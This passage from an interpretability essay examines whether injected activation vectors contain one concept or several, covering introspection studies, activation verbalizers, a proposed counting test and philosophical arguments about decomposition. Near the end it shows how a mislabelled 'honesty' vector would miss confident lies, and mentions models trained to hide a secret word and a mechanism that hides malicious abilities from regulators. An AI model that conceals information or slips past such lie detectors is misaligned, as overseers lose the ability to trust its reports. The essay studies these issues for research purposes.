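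*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a reason why a model's ability to detect an injected vector can differ from its ability to name the concept. Gemma3-27B answers "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts, and a set of components called gates maintains this default. Other components, called evidence carriers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

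A sum of two concepts may suppress the gates more if it activates the carriers for both, but a strong single concept would do the same. The amount of suppression therefore wouldn't show how many concepts are present, just as the alarm that goes off for anything red or square doesn't show what set it off. The number of concepts could still be available to the later mechanisms that name them.

### Models trained to describe activations

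Training can make these reports much more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% after. The trained model also named 71.2% of the concepts and made no false reports.

Gemma 2 9B, one of the trained models, rejected 94% of random vectors, but its training data included random vectors as examples to reject, so this isn't evidence that it is naturally sensitive to meaning. Detection depended on how the researchers made the vector. The model detected 91% of vectors from logistic regression probes, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the kind used in training, but only 1% of vectors from principal components, whose similarity was 0.29. It detected 64% of vectors from ridge regression, whose similarity was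 0.70. The sum of two perpendicular concept vectors of equal length has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them, so the model would probably detect many sums, but none of its training examples had two concepts as the right answer.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, did inject sums into a trained model. They trained the later layers of Gemma 3 27B to produce a short label for an SAE atom when given only the atom's direction. On new atoms, the labels agreed with existing ones between 52% and 81% of the time, depending on the test set. They then injected two atoms together, each at half the usual strength:

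| First atom | Second atom | Label for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and fatigue | Deadlines and timeframes | Deadlines and exhaustion |
| River names and descriptions | Overflowing | River overflow |
| Love and enthusiasm | Coffee and its contexts | Love of coffee |

These labels preserve something from both atoms, which is the best evidence so far that a model can describe a known mixture. But they are selected examples, and Meng and colleagues didn't ask how many concepts were present. "Deadlines and exhaustion" reads like a list of two concepts, while "love of coffee" could be the label of a single atom. The "of" can't have come from the sum, because adding vectors doesn't record how they are related. The model presumably supplied the most natural connection, and its training may have encouraged this by pairing one atom with one label in every example.

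A natural language autoencoder can be trained without labels. One model describes an activation in English, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with SAEs, which use a learned dictionary instead of ordinary English. Mentioning every important part of a mixture should help the second model rebuild it, so we might expect the descriptions to list the parts.

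Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such describers on word analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give something close to "queen". Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions at the position of the word itself named the target word (here, "queen"). One of the added words appeared in 27% to 34% of descriptions and the other in 45% to 78%, while the subtracted word almost never appeared.

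The describers usually named a concept that nobody had put into the sum. This may be the correct answer, even though it leaves out the parts. If the sum lies close to the vector for "queen", then "queen" describes it at least as well as "king, minus man, plus woman" does. A describer receives only the resulting vector, with no information about how the researchers made it. Analogies are also a special case, because the researchers chose sums that should have a one-word answer, unlike "bread" plus "justice".

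A description that names one concept doesn't show that the vector contains only one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied models that had learned to keep a secret word. They took the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, which should contain both the secret word and the idea of concealment. In three of the four models they tested, descriptions tended to reveal the word and mention concealment at different token positions. The researchers suggest that a dominant concept may crowd the other out of a short description.

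We could avoid this by giving a vector to one of the models described in *Activation Oracles* (2025) and asking directly how many concepts the vector contains. These models are trained to answer questions in ordinary language about activations, including differences between activations and SAE atoms.

### A test for mixtures

None of these studies asked a model how many concepts an injected vector contained. A direct test would inject a single-concept vector, a sum of two such vectors, and a random vector of the same length, and ask for the number of concepts after each injection. The model should choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "none", "one" and "two or more", before it names any concept. Otherwise, steering could make it mention both bread and justice, and it could then answer by counting those words in its own response.

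The strengths need care. Suppose *a* and *b* are perpendicular concept vectors of length 1, and a linear reader gives 1 for every concept vector. Such a reader can look as if it counts concepts:

| Injected vector | Concepts put in | Length | Linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2*a* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *a* + *b* | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (*a* + *b*)/√2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Random | None | 1 | 0 on average |

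The reader gives 2 for the sum, but it also gives 2 for a single concept at double strength. If we tested only *a* and *a* + *b*, we could mistake a measure of strength for a count. Matching the lengths doesn't solve the problem, because each concept in the shortened sum has only 71% of its original strength. The test therefore has to include each single concept and each sum at several strengths, to show whether the answer depends on the number of concepts or on their strength.

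It also needs control questions about numbers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection shifts the model's answers when it is unsure, so we could ask how many coins a stranger is holding. If injecting a sum of vectors also makes the model more likely to answer "two" to that question, we can learn little from its answer about concepts. As another control, we could mention one or two concepts in the prompt without injecting anything. Singh and colleagues did this with one concept.

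The choice of pairs matters too. "Bread" and "justice" would be a good first pair, because no common concept combines them. "Young" and "dog" would be harder, and we should compare their sum with the vector for "puppy". If the two vectors were the same, the model could not tell them apart, and "one" would be as good an answer as "two". If they differed, and the model answered "two" for the sum and "one" for "puppy", its answers would depend on more than the words that describe the vector.

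If a model could reliably tell known sums from their parts, we would have a reason to take its answers about disputed vectors, such as "formality" or "Einstein", more seriously. We could then check those answers against the way later layers process the vectors. But success on known sums wouldn't prove that the single-concept vectors are pure. The "bread" vector might itself be a mixture, and the model might answer "one" because there is a single word for the mixture.

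A model's failure to report how many concepts a vector contains would be harder to interpret. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the refusal direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model might therefore have information about the number of concepts and still deny noticing anything. A probe trained to tell sums from single concepts could show whether the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. We could also train the model to count concepts and test it on new ones, but it might then succeed because of that training rather than because it could already tell the difference.

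## The argument that the distinction belongs to the interpreter

Suppose researchers injected the "formality" vector, asked the model how many concepts it contained, and the model answered "one". A sceptic could reply that there was no right answer to give, because vectors don't come divided into concepts and only people divide them. The argument for this view goes as follows:

1. The network's state at a layer is the vector, not any decomposition of it.
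2. Several decompositions fit the evidence equally well.
3. To call one of them "pure", we have to draw on a human vocabulary of concepts.
4. Nothing in the network's computation depends on which decomposition we choose.
5. Therefore, the distinction between pure and mixed vectors belongs to the interpreter and not to the network.

### The vector and the evidence

The first premise is true, but not much follows from it. The number 12 isn't the same thing as 2 × 6 or 3 × 4 either, yet it has exactly one factorisation into primes, and 7 is prime no matter who describes it. Both facts follow from how whole numbers multiply. If we could only add, and allowed fractions and negative numbers, every number would be a sum of others in endlessly many ways and none would be special. The same is true of vectors if we only add them, so whether some vectors are special depends on what else the network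 does with them.

In the second premise, "the evidence" could mean the evidence researchers have now or all the evidence they could ever get. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference, but the difference existed before anyone tested for it. Similarly, two decompositions can fit a network's activations equally well, yet we can still distinguish them by testing how later layers respond.

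Two decompositions can also fit equally badly, and then the tie doesn't show that there is no better one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million atoms made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Stricter tests do rule out some decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a made-up component for every training input. It fits the training data perfectly, although we could build it without looking inside the network. It would fail their test, in which an adversary removes supposedly unnecessary components in any combination.

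However, someone has to decide how strict the test should be. If the adversary can try every combination, it can exploit random noise in parts of the network that are barely active, which could rule out decompositions that seem right. Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a fully satisfying answer, but they suggest considering which removals researchers might realistically want to perform. The interpreter's purposes therefore affect how strict the test should be, but whether a decomposition passes a given test still depends on the network.

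### The human vocabulary

Barez and colleagues point out that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" reflects human choices that may be subjective. But every description uses somebody's vocabulary, even when the thing described doesn't depend on us. Whales suckled their young before anyone used the word "mammal." We can also use interaction terms to define one kind of purity without naming any concept.

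We can even correct or extend our vocabulary by studying networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions an SAE atom that did better than the official labels in a dataset that marks which English sentences are acceptable. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. If the concepts came only from the interpreter, it would be hard to explain how the interpreter could learn them from a network.

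The third premise is stronger as a claim about content. Even if we established that a network responds to (1, 1) as a unit, "red square" might be one concept in one vocabulary and two in another, as Wittgenstein's and Goodman's examples suggest. This is a good reason to think that we supply the labels, but it doesn't show that the network makes no distinction of its own.

### The premise that carries the weight

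The fourth premise can be read in two ways. The trivial reading is that the network computes the same thing whatever decomposition we write down. This is true, but it doesn't show that the distinction belongs to the interpreter. Redrawing a map doesn't move a river either, and that doesn't make the river's course depend on the mapmaker. The argument needs the substantial reading, that no decomposition fits the computation better than the others.

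Whether that is true depends on the network. It holds if every later component reads the vector linearly, but it fails for the network with separate gates for colour and shape.

The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. If the computation favoured no decomposition over the others, no evidence could decide between them, and we could choose only by our own vocabulary. But if it does favour one, the conclusion is false, even though the first and third premises can still be true.

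A defender could restate the premise as the general principle that if we can transform one internal description into another without changing the model's behaviour, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the interpreter. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal along these lines by Barbiero and colleagues, but worry that researchers will pick transformations that suit human concepts and overlook structure that doesn't fit them.

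Even if we accept the principle, how much is up to the interpreter depends on the network. With a linear reader, we can switch to any other basis and adjust the weights to match. With the separate gates, we can list them in a different order, or double one gate's input and halve its output weight. But we can't replace red and square with the rotated axes and still have one gate per axis, so only the order and scale of the parts are up to us in that network.

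Language models seem to lie in between. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments, Gemma 2 9B was slightly more sensitive to concept vectors than to mixtures of them, which counts against the fourth premise in its strict form. But this doesn't show that the model favours one complete decomposition. Different components might favour different parts, and in some regions of activation space the model might not favour any decomposition.

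### No fact, or an unfamiliar one

The claim that the distinction belongs to the interpreter could mean that there is no fact of the matter about whether a vector is pure. It could also mean, more weakly, that there is a fact but it need not match human concepts.

Suppose a network has a gate that responds only when a text combines long words, politeness and an absence of jokes. A vector that switches this gate on would be one unit for the network, although we would describe it as three things. Conversely, a network might use one mechanism to avoid making things up and another to avoid leaving things out. Our single word "honesty" would then cover two of the network's units. In both cases, the number of units is a fact about the network, and we would get it wrong by counting words.

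If the strong conclusion is right, we can learn only about our own methods from experiments on purity. The weaker conclusion allows us to find out from them whether a vector is pure, though we may struggle to put the answer into words. The argument supports the strong conclusion only where the fourth premise holds, for example in a part of the network that reads everything linearly. The weaker conclusion is much easier to defend, because it requires only that our vocabulary and the network's units can differ.

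Perhaps only part of a decomposition is a fact about the model. Joshi and colleagues compare different sets of variables to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometric relations. For instance, the circle for the days of the week could be a fact about a model, while we choose the axes in its plane.

### Quine's linguist

W. V. Quine argued for a strong conclusion of this kind about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. When a rabbit runs past, they say "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) explains that Quine's main concern was that some possible meanings always apply in exactly the same situations, not that there are so many of them. Pointing at more rabbits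 therefore can't help the linguist choose between those meanings.

The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would suggest that the word means the whole rabbit. But the linguist first has to translate "is the same as", and if it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", then "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part". In much the same way, when we change the basis of an activation and adjust a linear reader's weights to match, the two changes cancel out.

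*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who face an opaque algorithm to Quine's linguist. But the engineers are in a better position, because the linguist can observe only what people say and do in various situations. The engineers can record every activation and weight in a network, run the same input as often as they like, and change a single number to see what happens. If the network has nonlinear readers, they may also find that they can't cancel out a change of basis while keeping the same gates, which is evidence about the parts.

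Quine thought that translation would remain open even if we knew every physical fact about the speaker. If he is right, we could inspect a network completely, find that a vector works as a single unit, and still not know whether it means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". That problem is about the vector's content, but inspection can still show whether the vehicle, the vector that carries the content, works as a single unit.

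Content is easier to interpret when the speaker and the interpreter find similar things plausible. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* shows that people can learn words despite infinitely many candidate meanings if they consider some more plausible than others. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that mutual understanding between people and AI models should rest on a shared conceptual structure, since using language in the same way isn't enough. A language model learns from human texts, so it may well share much of our conceptual structure, but we would have to check this, whereas we take it for granted with other people.

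### Carving at the joints

Plato compared dividing things into kinds to cutting up an animal at its joints. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the same metaphor for decomposing a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as fundamental units that we can't disentangle into "simpler, distinct factors", and compares them to the cells of an organism. Williams and colleagues use the name One True Decomposition for the assumption behind such language, that a network has a unique and natural set of parts regardless of what we want to explain.

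Researchers have good reasons to look for such parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the working assumptions of many researchers: activations store the variables of a computation, layers combine them in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can understand to some degree. If this is right, a decomposition that matches the variables should also explain what the network does with untested inputs, which we would have no reason to expect of an arbitrary decomposition. Single neurons and attention heads turned out to respond to unrelated things, but a different decomposition could still match the variables.

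Still, we need evidence about whether a network has natural joints, like a chicken, or can be sliced anywhere, like a sausage. Bushnaq and colleagues found about the same number of active components however many they allowed, which suggests joints, but different runs returned different components. They note that calling any components the true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also acknowledges that the field lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature and that the superposition hypothesis may be useful without being true. So even researchers who talk about joints seem to work in the hope that one true decomposition exists.

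### Different parts for different purposes

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one correct division into parts. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models for different aims. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as more real than the rest. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another breaks it down into the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, the right parts of a network might depend on whether we want to control its output, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem that larger dictionaries split an atom into narrower ones.

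Colour and shape are one way to divide the plane, and the rotated axes are a rival way. The biological examples don't quite fit this case, because organs consist of cells, while neither pair of axes is made of the other. A better comparison is classifying animals by ancestry and by diet. Killer whales belong with cows by ancestry and with sharks by diet, and biologists use both classifications. A pluralist can therefore accept rival decompositions as long as each helps to explain something.

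The interpreter's choice is still constrained. Williams and colleagues want to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and whether an intervention works doesn't depend on the interpreter. Joshi and colleagues suggest how the requirements might vary with the task. A yes-or-no classifier can use any invertible linear mixture of the underlying variables, because a linear boundary stays linear. Steering may only require finding the subspace that belongs to a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual directions.

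If we only wanted to edit a network, we might not need to know its own parts. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one component by hand so that their model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. A small adjustment to the same weight matrix, trained on 947 examples, balanced the intended effect against side effects better than the hand edit did.

A pluralist still needs a reason to expect that a decomposition will keep serving its purpose. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to the "pragmatic" approach of Nanda and colleagues, who judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Success on a test task is weak evidence of success on the real task if other explanations would also pass the test but fail on the real task.

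### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. They think researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They suggest that researchers instead say exactly what they want to explain and test neighbouring levels too.

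The right unit of analysis is sometimes a single neuron and sometimes a whole population. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it, so looking only at single neurons would have missed that information. But in some artificial networks, single units had a clear meaning, and changing them affected the network's behaviour.

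For the "formality" vector, the network may use a single direction, or it may use separate directions for long words, politeness and the absence of jokes. These hypotheses predict different responses in later layers when we add the components separately and together. We can therefore test the fourth premise on each vector, without assuming that the answer is always the same.

Finding an effect isn't enough to confirm a hypothesis. When researchers temporarily silenced a song region in the brains of zebra finches, the birds' singing suffered at once, but after permanent damage to the region it recovered. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupted circuits further along. Removing an atom from a language model could similarly disturb later layers without showing that the atom has the function its label describes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a related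 point by distinguishing six levels of claim, from a decoder being able to predict something about a feature from the activation to an explanation correctly predicting the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to.

Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and revising the unit if necessary. They cite, for example, the finding that many SAE atoms changed from run to run while their subspace stayed much the same. But here too, a stable unit isn't necessarily simple.

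### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's work offers a middle way. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a player who wants to win, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes his view that a true believer is just "a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". Belief then depends partly on an interpreter, because somebody has to adopt the strategy, but the interpreter doesn't decide whether the predictions come true.

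Dennett calls a regularity a "real pattern" if it lets us describe or predict something without listing every detail. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies this idea to grammar in language models, and compares grammar to beliefs. You probably believed that the moon isn't made of cheese before you read this sentence, although you may never have thought about it. Probably nothing in your head corresponded to exactly that belief, but attributing it to you is still a good way to predict what you would say. In the same way, a grammatical rule could be real in a language model without having its own circuit. The paper expresses doubt that interpretability research will give clean answers about which algorithms are "the real ones".

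We can apply the same test to purity. Two short rules, one about colour and one about shape, predict every response of the network with separate gates. If we use the rotated axes, each rule has to mention both axes. Colour and shape therefore belong to a real pattern in what this network does, even if an activation doesn't contain them as separate objects. This argument works only if the things to predict include the responses of later components.

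Real patterns don't guarantee a unique decomposition. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. Also, how economical a description is depends on the language we write it in, which is the difficulty "grue" raises.

### Relying on an "honesty" vector

Suppose a company labels a vector "honesty" and uses it to detect lies. The model has one direction for honesty and another for confidence, and the company's vector is the sum of the two. If each quantity is +1 or −1, the detector gives these readings:

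| Statement | Honesty | Confidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and confident | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Honest but hesitant | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dishonest but confident | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Dishonest and hesitant | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the company tests the vector only on confident truths and hesitant lies, the vector will separate them perfectly. But in use, it won't distinguish a confident lie from a hesitant truth.

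Someone who accepts the strong conclusion can still discover this problem by testing the vector on confident lies. But they can't argue that the vector is the real honesty vector and that the detector will therefore catch such lies. For them, the label summarizes past results, so they need to test the vector again on each new kind of text.

Someone who believes in one true decomposition would look for the network's own honesty feature and use that instead. Such a feature, if it exists, would explain why a detector keeps working on new texts. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that the model may not use the concept we want. Failing to find the concept in an SAE's dictionary also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. For example, SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good atoms for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

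For a pluralist, whether a vector stands for one concept or several depends on what the vector is for. If the company wants answers that are both honest and confident, the mixed vector may be a good way to steer the model, though it is a bad lie detector. It would be a mistake to treat success at one task as evidence of success at the other. Joshi and colleagues point out that steering shows we can control a behaviour with a vector, not that the model itself uses the vector as a variable. Reading a concept off an activation doesn't show this either. Linear probes could identify parts of speech in the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information they relied on hardly affected BERT's predictions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

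Hu and colleagues' approach would treat "honesty", "confidence" and "both" as rival hypotheses, which confident lies and hesitant truths can distinguish. Further rivals will remain, since the vector might track whether a statement is true, whether most people believe it, or whether the model's internal state represents it as true. These usually occur together, but unlike Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts, one can occur without the others. Jokes, fiction and honest mistakes are useful test cases because, as Williams and colleagues note, they can all involve false statements without being lies.

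On Dennett's view, the company can keep the label as long as "honesty" predicts the model's behaviour better than simpler alternatives such as "confidence". It doesn't have to show that honesty has a single mechanism. But it should expect exceptions, and it needs to know where they are before it relies on the detector for anything important.

Even if a vector were pure, the company would still have to decide what to count as dishonest. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that hold back information. One hides a model's malicious abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A vector for concealment might be active in all three. Which of them to prevent is an ethical question that inspecting the network won't answer.
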